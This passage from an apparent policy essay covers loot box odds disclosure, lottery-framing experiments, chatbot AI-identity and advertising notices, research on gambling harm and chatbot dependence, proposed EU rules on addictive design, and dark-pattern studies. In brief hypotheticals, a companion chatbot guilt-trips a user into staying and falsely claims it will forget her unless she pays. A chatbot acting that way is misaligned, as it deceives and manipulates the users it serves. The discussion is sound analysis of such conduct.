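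Xiao and Lund accepted disclosure in any format because "easy to find" is partly a matter of opinion. This made the coding more reliable, but a game could pass even if hardly anyone would see its odds. Checking whether the odds appear on the purchase page without a tap could avoid this trade-off, because that is just as objective as checking whether they exist.

Enforcement was also weak. In 2021, *What are the odds?* found that only 64% of 75 British iPhone games with loot boxes disclosed odds, despite Apple's rule. Apple takes a commission of 15% to 30% on each sale, which gives it a financial reason not to remove popular games. Xiao and Lund sent the January results to Ukie and the government in June 2024, with evidence against each game that broke the rules. After the July deadline, all of the games were still on sale, and 70 still had loot boxes without odds. Ukie had threatened to have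 offending games delisted, but it can't remove games itself and depends on the app stores to do it.

Companies did respond to some outside scrutiny. In the July sample, 19 of the 68 games that researchers had studied before mentioned loot boxes on their store page. None of the 13 games that researchers had not studied did. Only two games in the January sample met both the store-page and odds requirements. They came from companies that had helped to design the principles, and the advertising regulator had already censured both for failing to disclose loot boxes.

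### Misleading odds and prices in gems

An audit that checks whether odds are disclosed cannot establish whether players understand them. The FTC addressed that question in its case against Cognosphere, the developer of Genshin Impact. According to ICPEN's *FTC takes action against Genshin Impact Game Developer*, the complaint alleged that the company had deceived players about the odds of winning rare prizes and the real cost of in-game purchases. It also alleged that Cognosphere had marketed loot boxes unfairly to children and broken a children's privacy law. In January 2025 the company agreed to pay $20 million and to stop children under 16 from making purchases without parental consent.

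The settlement also requires Cognosphere to disclose odds and currency exchange rates, and to let players buy loot boxes directly with real money. The company promised more in-game information about virtual currency and rewards, according to Android Authority (2025). In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported only part of the case, and distinguished the alleged deception about odds and prices from the allegedly unfair marketing to children and teenagers. To prove the deception, an assessor has to compare the impression players got with the true odds, not just check that a number appears on a screen.

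Private currencies make prices hard to judge. Suppose a box costs 250 gems and the shop sells gems only in bundles of 400 for EUR 3.99. The box costs about EUR 2.49, but the player has to work this out and must spend EUR 3.99 to get it. CPC Network's *Key principles on in-game virtual currencies* (2025), issued by the EU's national consumer authorities, treats spending such a currency as a purchase under consumer law. Bird & Bird explains that shops should therefore show each item's price in real money. Agence Europe adds that companies should avoid concealing costs or forcing players to buy currency.

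The principles set out how the authorities read existing law, and the European Commission (2025) describes them as minimum requirements. Two industry associations call them "misinterpretations of EU consumer law", according to GamesMarket. On the day the network published the principles, it opened a case against Star Stable Entertainment, a Swedish games company, and gave it a month to respond. If the authorities' reading prevails, auditors can easily test for disclosure by opening a game's shop and checking for a price in euros beside the price in gems.

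### What buyers do with the odds

Xiao, Fraser and Newall (2022), in *Opening Pandora's Loot Box*, surveyed 879 adult players in mainland China, recruited mainly through gaming forums. Of the 428 who had bought loot boxes in the past year, 84.6% had seen the odds at some point. Of those who had, 72.4% said the odds had not affected their purchases, 19.3% said they had bought fewer boxes and 8.3% said they had bought more. These answers are self-reported, and the survey does not show how many players saw the odds when they paid.

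Experiments give better evidence because researchers can vary the information people see and observe how much they offer to pay. Cordes, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Werner (2024), in *What drives demand for loot boxes?*, asked 617 people in the UK to bid for simple lotteries. Each lottery had a 1% chance of a jackpot of 100 to 180 coins and a larger chance of 10 coins, and otherwise paid nothing. One group saw the exact odds, while another saw only the combined chance of winning either prize, much as a game might give one figure for a whole category of cards. Hiding the separate odds raised the average bid by 45%.

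A third group saw the exact odds along with the five best results from 400 draws. They knew how the researchers had picked these results, so the results told them nothing new about the lottery. Their bids were still 43% higher than the first group's. People correctly expected one jackpot in 100 draws in 85% of their answers when they saw only the exact odds, but in only 62% when they also saw the selected wins. Games also publicize wins selectively. Clash Royale, for example, notifies a player's clan when the player first gets a valuable item, but not when they get a common one. A seller can comply fully with a duty to publish odds and still advertise only the wins.

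When Cordes and colleagues combined hidden odds with selected wins, bids doubled. In a second experiment with 414 people, they added unbiased information about the results and a statement that the two prizes were not equally likely. People became less optimistic about the jackpot, but their bids did not fall significantly, which is a serious problem for disclosure as a remedy.

Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets*, paired 401 sellers with 401 buyers and let most of the sellers choose how to present a lottery. When sellers could hide the odds, show selected wins or do both, they used at least one of these methods 91% of the time. Buyers who saw a plain lottery with full odds were willing to pay about 13 coins on average, roughly three times what it was worth. They expected about five jackpots in 100 draws, when the odds implied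 one. With the odds hidden and selected wins shown, buyers were willing to pay about 23 coins and expected 21 jackpots.

Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues conclude that regulators should require transparency, and hiding the odds clearly made buyers' estimates worse. But buyers overpaid even with full disclosure. Paying 13 coins isn't necessarily a mistake, since some people enjoy a long shot, but it is a mistake to expect five times too many jackpots. These were plain lotteries for small sums, without the music or social pressure of a real game, so the effects may differ in size in real games.

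### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Chatbot laws apply the same approach to identity. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must show a clear and conspicuous notice that it is artificial. The operator must always tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation it must remind them of this and suggest a break. New York's law on AI companions requires a notice to users of all ages at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure more broadly, for systems that interact directly with people, unless it is obvious that they are dealing with AI.

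An auditor could test these duties much as Xiao and Lund tested games. The auditor would register one account to a 15-year-old and another to an adult, keep a conversation going on each for more than three hours, and record when each notice appeared. The results should distinguish between notices in the terms of service, in a permanent line at the edge of the screen, and in a message inside the conversation. The auditor would also need a rule for pauses, since an operator might restart the three-hour clock whenever a user stops typing for a few minutes. The auditor should also ask the companion character repeatedly, in different words, whether it is human, because its answers might contradict the notice.

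Disclosure notices can have a large effect when the information is new. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Some of the calls came from a chatbot, and when it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers seem to have found the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic once they knew what it was. The change was not necessarily for the better, since some customers may have turned down an offer that suited them.

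But people can believe a notice without becoming harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Some participants saw a label attributing the text to an AI, some saw one attributing it to a human expert, and some saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the arguments persuaded them. It is reasonable to be persuaded by a good argument whoever wrote it, but the result also means that an identity notice offers little protection against a misleading one.

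Neither study tested repeated reminders to people who have chosen a companion chatbot. Most of these users presumably know that it is a machine, so they learn nothing new from a reminder after three hours. The suggestion to take a break may be more useful because it interrupts the conversation. An operator could test this by varying the timing of reminders at random and comparing how long people stay and how often they return. Without such a test, a perfect compliance record would show only that the operator displayed the messages.

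Labels on sponsored answers are more likely to tell users something they don't know. A user who asks for running shoe recommendations cannot tell from the reply whether a shoe company paid for them. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label advertisements and keep them separate from answers. An auditor can check for a label beside a separate advertisement. It is much harder to check whether payment has made the answer itself serve the advertiser's interests over the user's.

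Users may also ignore a label inside a conversation. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product advertisements into its replies and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to detect the advertising and tended to prefer replies with unlabelled advertising. When the chatbot showed an advertising notice, people tried to change their settings by typing requests to the chatbot instead of clicking the notice. A label that works on a search page may therefore need a different form in a chat.

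Even a notice that everyone reads does little against emotional pressure. If a companion chatbot responds to "goodnight" by saying that it hates being left alone, a user who knows it is an AI may still stay because leaving feels unkind. The app would pass every disclosure check, since the notice was present, true and visible when the user decided to stay.

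## Testing for harm and dependence

A buyer can know the odds and the price of a loot box and still spend more than they can afford. Some researchers and legislators therefore look at what happens to users, regardless of what the seller told them. If the heaviest users of a design also tend to have gambling problems, debts or a dependence they want to escape, they treat this as evidence against the design. Since 2018, studies of loot boxes have repeatedly found that people who spend more on them tend to have more severe gambling problems. Research on chatbots is newer, but the European Commission already wants to make emotional dependence a legal criterion.

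### Loot box spending and problem gambling

David Zendle and Paul Cairns published an early large survey, *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, in 2018. They asked 7,422 players about their spending and gave them the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard questionnaire. One of its nine questions asks whether a person has bet more than they could afford to lose. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling.

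Players with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes, and differences in severity accounted for 5.4% of the variation in spending. For in-game purchases with known contents, the figure was only 0.4%. If people with gambling problems simply spent more on everything in games, the two figures should have been similar. The gap suggests that the random contents matter, either because of what they do to players or because of which players they attract.

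The participants were volunteers recruited online, and some may have wanted to make loot boxes look bad. But Zendle and Cairns found a link of similar size when they surveyed another 1,172 people in 2019. The same year, *Adolescents and loot boxes*, by Zendle, Rachel Meyer and Harriet Over, reported a stronger link among 1,155 players aged 16 to 18.

Later researchers pooled the results of many surveys. Stephanie Garea and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming and loot box spending*, found a correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and problem gambling. Stuart Spicer and colleagues (2022), in *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming*, found a correlation of 0.27.

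| Source | Type of spending compared with gambling severity | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Zendle and Cairns, 7,422 players | Loot boxes | 5.4% |
| Zendle and Cairns, 7,422 players | Other in-game purchases | 0.4% |
| Zendle, Meyer and Over, 1,155 players aged 16 to 18 | Loot boxes | 12.0% |
| Garea and colleagues, pooled studies | Loot boxes | 6.8% |
| Spicer and colleagues, pooled studies | Loot boxes | 7.3% |

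A correlation of 0 means that two quantities have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise together along a perfectly straight line. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation they have in common, so the correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and gambling severity corresponds to about 7%. A straight-line model based on spending leaves the other 93% of the variation in gambling severity unexplained.

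If loot box spending and gambling severity both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.26 would put about 58% of the people in the upper half for spending in the upper half for gambling severity too, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Actual gambling severity does not follow a bell curve, because most players have few or no symptoms and a few have many. Still, the example shows why nobody could diagnose a gambling problem from a player's loot box receipts. A link of this size can still matter to a regulator if millions of people buy loot boxes.

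The surveys are less useful for telling one loot box from another. Zendle, Cairns and colleagues (2020) found that the link between loot box spending and problem gambling held for boxes with and without a way to cash out (*Paying for loot boxes is linked to problem gambling, regardless of specific features like cash-out and pay-to-win*). This is a problem for British gambling law, which treats the possibility of cashing out as decisive. It is also a problem for any attempt to find the most manipulative boxes by looking for the most harmed players, since the evidence of harm applies to loot boxes as a category.

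### Three explanations for one correlation

Loot boxes might cause gambling problems. Spritzer and colleagues point to two mechanisms that loot boxes share with slot machines. Rewards arrive after an unpredictable number of attempts, which encourages people to keep trying. Psychologists call this variable-ratio reinforcement. Players also experience near misses, which are losing results that look almost like wins. A teenager who gets used to both in a football game might later find betting familiar and attractive.

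It is also possible that people who already gamble too much buy loot boxes because they offer a similar thrill. Or a trait such as impulsivity could lead people both to gamble too much and to buy loot boxes. Each of these explanations may be true of some players.

In another survey, *Loot boxes and problem gambling* (2022), Spicer and colleagues asked people which came first, loot boxes or gambling. About a fifth of the gamblers said loot boxes had contributed to their gambling, and a similar share of respondents said gambling had led them to loot boxes. People are not very reliable judges of what caused their habits, but these answers don't support a single explanation for everyone.

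Studies that follow people over time can provide better evidence. Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark (2023), in *The gamblers of the future?*, surveyed young adults twice, six months apart. Among the 415 who did not gamble at the start, those who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have begun gambling by the second survey. An existing gambling habit cannot explain this, because these people had none, but impulsivity still could. An impulsive person may try loot boxes before betting because loot boxes are easier to reach at a younger age.

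*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed from a game* (Zendle, 2019) examined how players' spending changed when the game Heroes of the Storm stopped selling loot boxes. Problem gamblers' spending fell, unlike that of other players. This suggests that loot boxes had led people with gambling problems to spend more, but it does not show that the boxes had caused those problems. The study had only 112 participants.

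Laboratory evidence also supports part of the mechanism. Chanel Larche and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses, and Greater Urge to Open More Loot Boxes*, found the effects that the title describes. But an urge in a laboratory is very different from a gambling problem, and no ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign teenagers to years of buying loot boxes.

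Brazil's ban on selling loot boxes to minors, which Spritzer and colleagues call a natural experiment, could help fill some of this gap. Researchers could track gambling problems among adolescents in Brazil and in a similar country without a ban. A fall in Brazil alone would be evidence that loot boxes contribute to gambling problems, provided that purchases there had actually fallen and players had not switched to another gambling-like product.

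In its 2022 response to a call for evidence on loot boxes, the UK government accepted the association but said that research had not established a causal link. That is a fair description of the surveys, although game companies have an interest in that reading. Most people who buy loot boxes do not have a gambling problem, and nearly all the studies rely on what players remember spending. Some respondents may even have had loot boxes in mind when they answered the questions about gambling, which would inflate the correlation. Whether researchers find harm also depends on what they measure. Peter Etchells, Alexandra Morgan and Daniel Quintana (2022) reported that *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*.

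The longitudinal result makes it harder to attribute the whole correlation to existing gamblers. Some causal effect seems likely, though its size is unknown. Even if loot boxes caused no gambling problems, it would matter that companies earn more from people with such problems. The complaint would then be that companies exploit a weakness, and a regulator would need evidence of how they treat those customers.

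### Where the money comes from

James Close and colleagues combined survey data on 7,767 loot box buyers in *Secondary analysis of loot box data* (2021). The top 5% of spenders provided about half of the revenue, so they spent on average about 19 times as much as everyone else. Spending in this sample was related to the severity of gambling problems and hardly at all to income, although companies sometimes describe such customers as wealthy enthusiasts.

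Purchase records avoid the problem of faulty memory. Zendle, Elena Petrovskaya and Heather Wardle (2020), in *How do loot boxes make money?*, analysed about 1.5 million purchases by some 386,000 players of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive in China. The top 1% of buyers accounted for about a quarter of the spending.

Concentrated spending alone does not prove harm, since a few devoted collectors may also buy most of the expensive model trains. To distinguish collectors from people in trouble, a researcher needs to know both what each person spent and how that person is doing. Surveys measure wellbeing well but spending poorly, and the reverse is true of purchase records. A game company could send a questionnaire to a sample of its customers and match the answers to their accounts. Outsiders can do this only if the company cooperates or players hand over their records.

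### Measuring dependence on a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest early trial of chatbot dependence. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They divided participants into nine groups by combining three forms of interaction (text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended).

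The researchers used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The dependence scale adapts questions about relationships between people, such as how distressed someone would be by separation. Problematic use covers signs known from addiction research, such as losing control over time spent using the chatbot.

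On average, participants ended the four weeks slightly less lonely, but they also socialised less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change. Voice initially seemed to protect against loneliness and dependence better than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did. They also tended to make people less dependent, which is some evidence against the idea that intimate topics create dependence.

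The most widely reported finding was that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. However, Fang and colleagues did not assign how much people used it, so this finding is a correlation, like the ones for loot boxes. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use chatbots more, or a third factor, such as a recent bereavement, may cause both.

In experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. They measured relief over sessions and days, but each conversation could make a person feel better while the habit gradually replaces friends. A short study and a long one could therefore produce opposite results for the same product.

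Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a design feature by itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they adjusted a model's internal activity to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking. They ran trials with 3,532 people, some of whom used the models for a month. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, and a month of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health. Toning down a very affectionate chatbot might therefore make users more attached to it, if the original had been off-putting.

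Averages can hide serious problems among a small group of users. Jason Phang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues, just as a few players account for much of the revenue from loot boxes. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people.

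OpenAI published this estimate in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which also reported that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether the chatbot's replies to emotional reliance and mental health crises were acceptable. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, and they concern the replies, not diagnoses of users. They still give some idea of how much trained assessors can disagree even with full access to the text.

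Evidence on minors is thinner, although the new rules mostly concern them. In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds. Galissaire (2026) reports in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that 59% of those who used companion chatbots spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose chatbots. Half of the regular users of companion chatbots had negative emotions at least weekly, versus 38% of all respondents.

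Galissaire warns against reading these figures as evidence of addiction, and unhappy teenagers may turn to companions for comfort. Wanting to spend less time on something is still a useful measure because it relies on the user's own judgement. A teenager who regrets chatting for half an hour would count as harmed, but one who is glad to have chatted for two hours would not. However, the measure may miss people who have become so attached that they no longer want to cut down.

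### Emotional dependence in the KIDS Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would restrict children's access to social media and impose design duties on other services. Article 14 applies to companion chatbots and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*

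Because the rule uses the word "likely", an authority can act before a child becomes dependent and without proving that the company wanted this. The wording also leaves companionship itself legal. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the aim more broadly, saying chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*). A chatbot that comforts a child after a bad day acts somewhat like a friend, but under the quoted wording it breaks the rule only if it does so in a way likely to make the child dependent.

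Roeingh considers this boundary unclear. A child may confide in the same companion every evening without obvious harm. Harm may begin when the chatbot acts upset when the child says goodbye, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. The same design might affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

The rule for social media is more concrete. According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), Article 9 prohibits designs "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. It names several, including autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back and rewards that users lose if they stay away. An assessor can look for these on a screen before studying how users respond, which is harder.

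Some of the chatbot duties are equally easy to check. By default, a chatbot would not be allowed to reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. An assessor could mention a favourite song from a test account registered to a 14-year-old, then ask for music recommendations the next day. To pass, the chatbot must not draw on the earlier mention of the song. If the assessor mentions suicidal thoughts from another account, the chatbot must still take them into account the following day. Chatbots built into social networks and games would not be allowed to switch on automatically or appear prominently, which an assessor can check within minutes.

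These duties would apply unless the provider had established that a user was an adult. Providers would also have to assess risks before release and, unless they were micro or small companies, monitor them afterwards. The authorities that supervise the EU's AI Act would enforce the chatbot rules.

New York's governor took a different approach in October 2026, signing a law that restricts twelve categories of companion features for users under 18, including simulating emotions, flattering users and reusing what they confide (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). An assessor can check for simulated emotions without predicting whether anyone will become dependent, but such a law can also prohibit harmless kindness.

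Both methods face objections. ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that parental controls suit the differences between families better than uniform bans or sweeping restrictions. Parents know things about a child that no regulator could, but the French survey casts doubt on how much they know about chatbots. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while their parents' answers implied 26%. Only 32% of parents felt well enough supported to help their children with it.

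### Addictive design in the Digital Fairness Act

The Commission's other proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of November 2026, also covers adults. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Until now, the term had been used in speeches and reports, where it didn't need an exact definition.

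Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) explains that companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered requiring companies to disable them by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

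Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the result to cookie banners, which leave people to protect themselves through tiresome settings. The comparison seems apt for a feature that encourages compulsive use, since the people who most need to switch it off may be the least likely to do so. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be off by default.

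An off switch for autoplay is easy to test because the next video either starts or doesn't. With a companion chatbot, an assessor would first have to decide what the switch should change. The company might remove expressions of affection but still have the character ask a new question after every answer. Someone would then have to find out which of the two had been keeping users in the conversation.

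The proposal also treats a decision to continue using a service as a commercial decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this clarification in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Consumer law could then apply to an extra hour of conversation with a chatbot even if the user buys nothing. A breach of the new digital duties would automatically count as unfair, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

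The draft would also extend the legal idea of vulnerability beyond age and disability to personal circumstances. That could include loneliness, but only if it is "of such gravity as to impair the consumer’s judgment", as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes the draft. A company could easily argue that an ordinary evening of loneliness does not meet that standard. Both texts are still proposals, so the wording may change.

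### What a provider would have to measure

To comply meaningfully with Article 14, a provider would have to define dependence. It could use a score on the scale that Fang and colleagues used, but someone would have to choose the score at which attachment becomes dependence. Researchers would also have to validate the scale for minors, because a 12-year-old who says they would miss a chatbot may mean it the way they would about a game.

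The provider would then need a comparison, because "likely to create" is a causal claim. Knowing that the most devoted users are dependent does not help, since they might have become attached to any chatbot. The obvious method is to give randomly chosen users a version without the suspect feature, such as expressions of longing, and compare their scores with everyone else's after several months. This would be easier to defend ethically than exposing children to a new risk, because nobody would receive anything more dangerous than the product already on sale.

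If dependence is rare, the trial would have to be large. If 0.15% of users became dependent without a feature and 0.3% with it, a researcher would need about 15,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The MIT and OpenAI trial had about 109 in each of its nine groups. A university would struggle to recruit over 30,000 teenagers for a trial lasting months, but a large chatbot company could enrol that many in an afternoon. It already records how long users talk, at what hour and how soon they return.

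An outside assessor therefore depends on the company for evidence, and the company has little reason to collect it if it expects unwelcome results. Regulators could require the trial, specify the outcomes in advance and demand the results in a form that independent researchers can check. Otherwise, a risk assessment might be only a few pages on why the company considers dependence unlikely.

Companies replace models every few months, so a version that proves harmful in a six-month trial may be off the market by the time the results arrive. Testers could instead look for early signs that predict later dependence, such as repeated failed attempts to cut down. But someone would first have to run long studies to show that these signs predict dependence, and check them again when a new model behaves differently.

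### Harm and manipulation are different things

Even a perfect measure of dependence would not measure manipulation. A widower might talk every evening to a chatbot that answers honestly, never asks for more of his time and encourages him to ring his daughter, and still become so attached that he stops seeing friends. That would be a harm, and a good reason to change the product or offer him help, but it is hard to identify any trick or pressure that the chatbot used.

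A chatbot can also manipulate a user without causing measurable harm or dependence. In a hypothetical case, a companion chatbot falsely tells a user that it will forget her unless she upgrades tonight. She pays EUR 5, enjoys the premium version and cancels a month later with no ill effects. The chatbot deceived her and hurried her into a purchase, yet she would score normally on every scale of loneliness, dependence and problematic use.

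Harm is still the main reason to care about manipulation, and evidence of it can help regulators decide where to look first. For example, the gap between loot boxes and other in-game purchases drew attention to random rewards when players were complaining about many kinds of in-game spending. But determining whether a chatbot manipulated a particular user requires examining what it wrote to her and how that affected her decision, because her wellbeing a year later cannot settle the question.

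## Lists of banned interface designs

A regulator can list the interface designs it objects to and check whether sellers use them. The Amazon settlement did this for a single design when it barred the wording of one decline button. A general list covers every shop and app, and an assessor who uses it doesn't have to show that a design misled, harmed or even influenced anyone.

Choosing and wording the entries is the hard part. Designers and academics have worked on this since 2010, and most of the designs on the European Commission's proposed blacklist appeared in their catalogues years ago.

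### From one designer's catalogue to 64 types

Harry Brignull, a British designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks that "make you buy or sign up for things that you didn't mean to" (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, *Dark Patterns at Scale*, 2019). He registered a website to collect examples and gave them memorable names. A "roach motel" is easy to get into and hard to get out of, like a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to end. "Confirmshaming" means wording the option to decline so that it embarrasses the customer, as in "No thanks, I hate saving money". Brignull and many researchers have since switched to the term "deceptive design", which *Theorizing Deception* (2024) describes as more accurate and free of the association between darkness and badness.

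Other researchers made lists for their own fields. José Zagal and colleagues described seven dark patterns in games. Christoph Bösch and colleagues added privacy designs such as forced registration, where people must open an account to use a function. *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) found 69 types described across eight academic works.

In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues grouped Brignull's types into five broader categories: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. In 2019 Mathur and colleagues kept some of these labels, changed others and added categories from research on sales techniques. The table shows how the three lists classify five designs.

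| Design | Brignull | Gray and colleagues | Mathur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subscription that is easy to start and hard to end | Roach motel | Obstruction | Hard to cancel, a type of obstruction |
| A trial or single payment that turns into a recurring charge | Forced continuity | Sneaking | Hidden subscription, a type of sneaking |
| Colours and sizes that draw the eye to one option | Misdirection | Interface interference | Visual interference, a type of misdirection |
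| The same request over and over | None | Nagging | None |
| "Only 3 left in stock" | None | None | Low-stock message, a type of scarcity |

Brignull used "misdirection" only for visual tricks. Mathur and colleagues gave those tricks a different name and used "misdirection" for a wider category that also includes confusing or shaming language. Two surveys of the same website could therefore report different amounts of misdirection and both be correct.

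In *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (2024), Gray, Cristiana Santos, Nataliia Bielova and Thomas Mildner merged lists from academics and regulators to try to settle the vocabulary. They reduced over 200 patterns to 64 types on three levels, according to *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise and Avoid Dark Patterns on Social Media* (2025). The top two levels describe general strategies that could appear in any technology, while the lowest describes the form they take in a particular setting. The researchers reclassified nagging, previously a main category, as a kind of forced action. They also moved scarcity, urgency and social proof (messages about what other customers are doing) under a new heading, social engineering.

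The three levels are useful to a regulator because some go out of date faster than others. "Obstruction" will probably still make sense in twenty years, but a company can get around a ban on requiring a phone call to cancel by requiring a letter.

### What the entries have in common

Mathur and colleagues proposed five attributes to explain why the listed designs belong together. A design is asymmetric if it makes one option harder or less attractive to choose than another, covert if users cannot see how it affects them, and deceptive if it creates false beliefs. The other two attributes are hiding information until late in the process and restricting users' options.

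No attribute applies to every entry. Confirmshaming is asymmetric but not covert, since anyone can see the purpose of the button's wording. A subscription that customers can cancel only by phone is restrictive even if the shop says so openly. A later paper by Mathur and others added a sixth attribute, disparate treatment, to cover games that disadvantage some players, such as those who don't pay. So the list is closer to Cohen's view of manipulation as a cluster of features than to any definition based on one essential feature.

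The attributes are also not enough to condemn a design. A large green "Buy" button beside a small grey "Back" link is asymmetric, and a shop that accepts only cards is restrictive. Mathur and colleagues avoid some of these cases by counting only designs that undermine users' decisions to the shop's advantage, so they leave out generous return policies and multiple product photos, although both help to sell things. But the assessor then has to judge whether a design undermines a decision, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

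*Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) suggests comparing a design with what the feature normally does. Under this test, a design is a dark pattern if it lacks some standard functions and the difference benefits the company at the user's expense. A standard shopping basket contains what the customer put in it, so a basket that adds a greeting card the customer didn't choose is a dark pattern. This test handles new designs better than a fixed list, because the assessor needs only a description of how the feature normally works. However, someone has to decide what is normal, and if most subscriptions are hard to cancel, companies will say that this is the standard.

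### How a crawler searched 11,000 shops

Mathur and colleagues wanted to know how common dark patterns were, which earlier catalogues of examples could not show. They started with 361,102 popular websites. A commercial service classified 46,569 of them as shops, and language detection identified 19,455 of those as English.

A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, then searched each shop for products. It ranked links by how closely their addresses resembled those of known product pages, and it recognised a product page by its "Add to cart" button. It stopped after 100 pages or 15 minutes and kept at most five product pages per shop. It collected 53,180 product pages from 11,286 shops.

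A second crawler imitated a customer. It chose options such as size and colour, added the product to the cart, opened the cart and continued to the checkout, but never paid. It saved the pages' code and took a screenshot whenever something changed. In a test, it reached the checkout from 66 of 100 product pages.

The crawler divided what it had saved into about 13 million pieces of text, such as button labels and stock notices. The researchers replaced every number with a placeholder, so that "Only 3 left" and "Only 5 left" became identical, and removed duplicates, which left about 1.3 million pieces. A clustering algorithm sorted these into 10,277 groups by the words they contained. Grouping similar messages made it practical for a person to look through them for dark patterns, which the algorithm did not detect.

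One researcher read the groups and kept the 1,768 that looked relevant. Two researchers then both examined the same 200, using the screenshots and visiting the websites for context. After the team resolved their disagreements, one researcher examined the rest.

"Dark Patterns at Scale", a 2019 study that crawled about 11,000 shopping sites, found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites (11.1%) and sorted the patterns into 15 types. Popular sites were more likely to have them. The most common types were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393), notices of other customers' activity (313) and confirmshaming (169). The crawler found only 31 subscriptions that were hard to cancel and seven shops that slipped extra products into the basket.

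About 82% of the 1,818 cases involved urgency, scarcity or social proof, none of which was among Gray's five categories. If Mathur and colleagues had used the older list unchanged, they would have reported a much lower figure for the same websites. A prevalence rate therefore means little without the list of designs used to calculate it.

They also checked whether any messages were false. Every four hours for five days, the crawler returned to sites whose messages changed. They classed a countdown timer as deceptive if it restarted with the same offer, or if the offer remained after time ran out. Of the 393 timers, 157 were deceptive. They also found 29 deceptive activity notices, most of them on sites that used a random number generator or repeated old notices forever. Only 17 of the 632 low-stock messages were demonstrably false, and 16 of those reduced the supposed stock on a fixed schedule.

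These figures are minimums. The researchers left out activity notices sent by a shop's own server because they could not see how the server produced them. They also ignored stock figures that never changed during the five days, so they would have missed a shop that displayed "Only 2 left" for a year.

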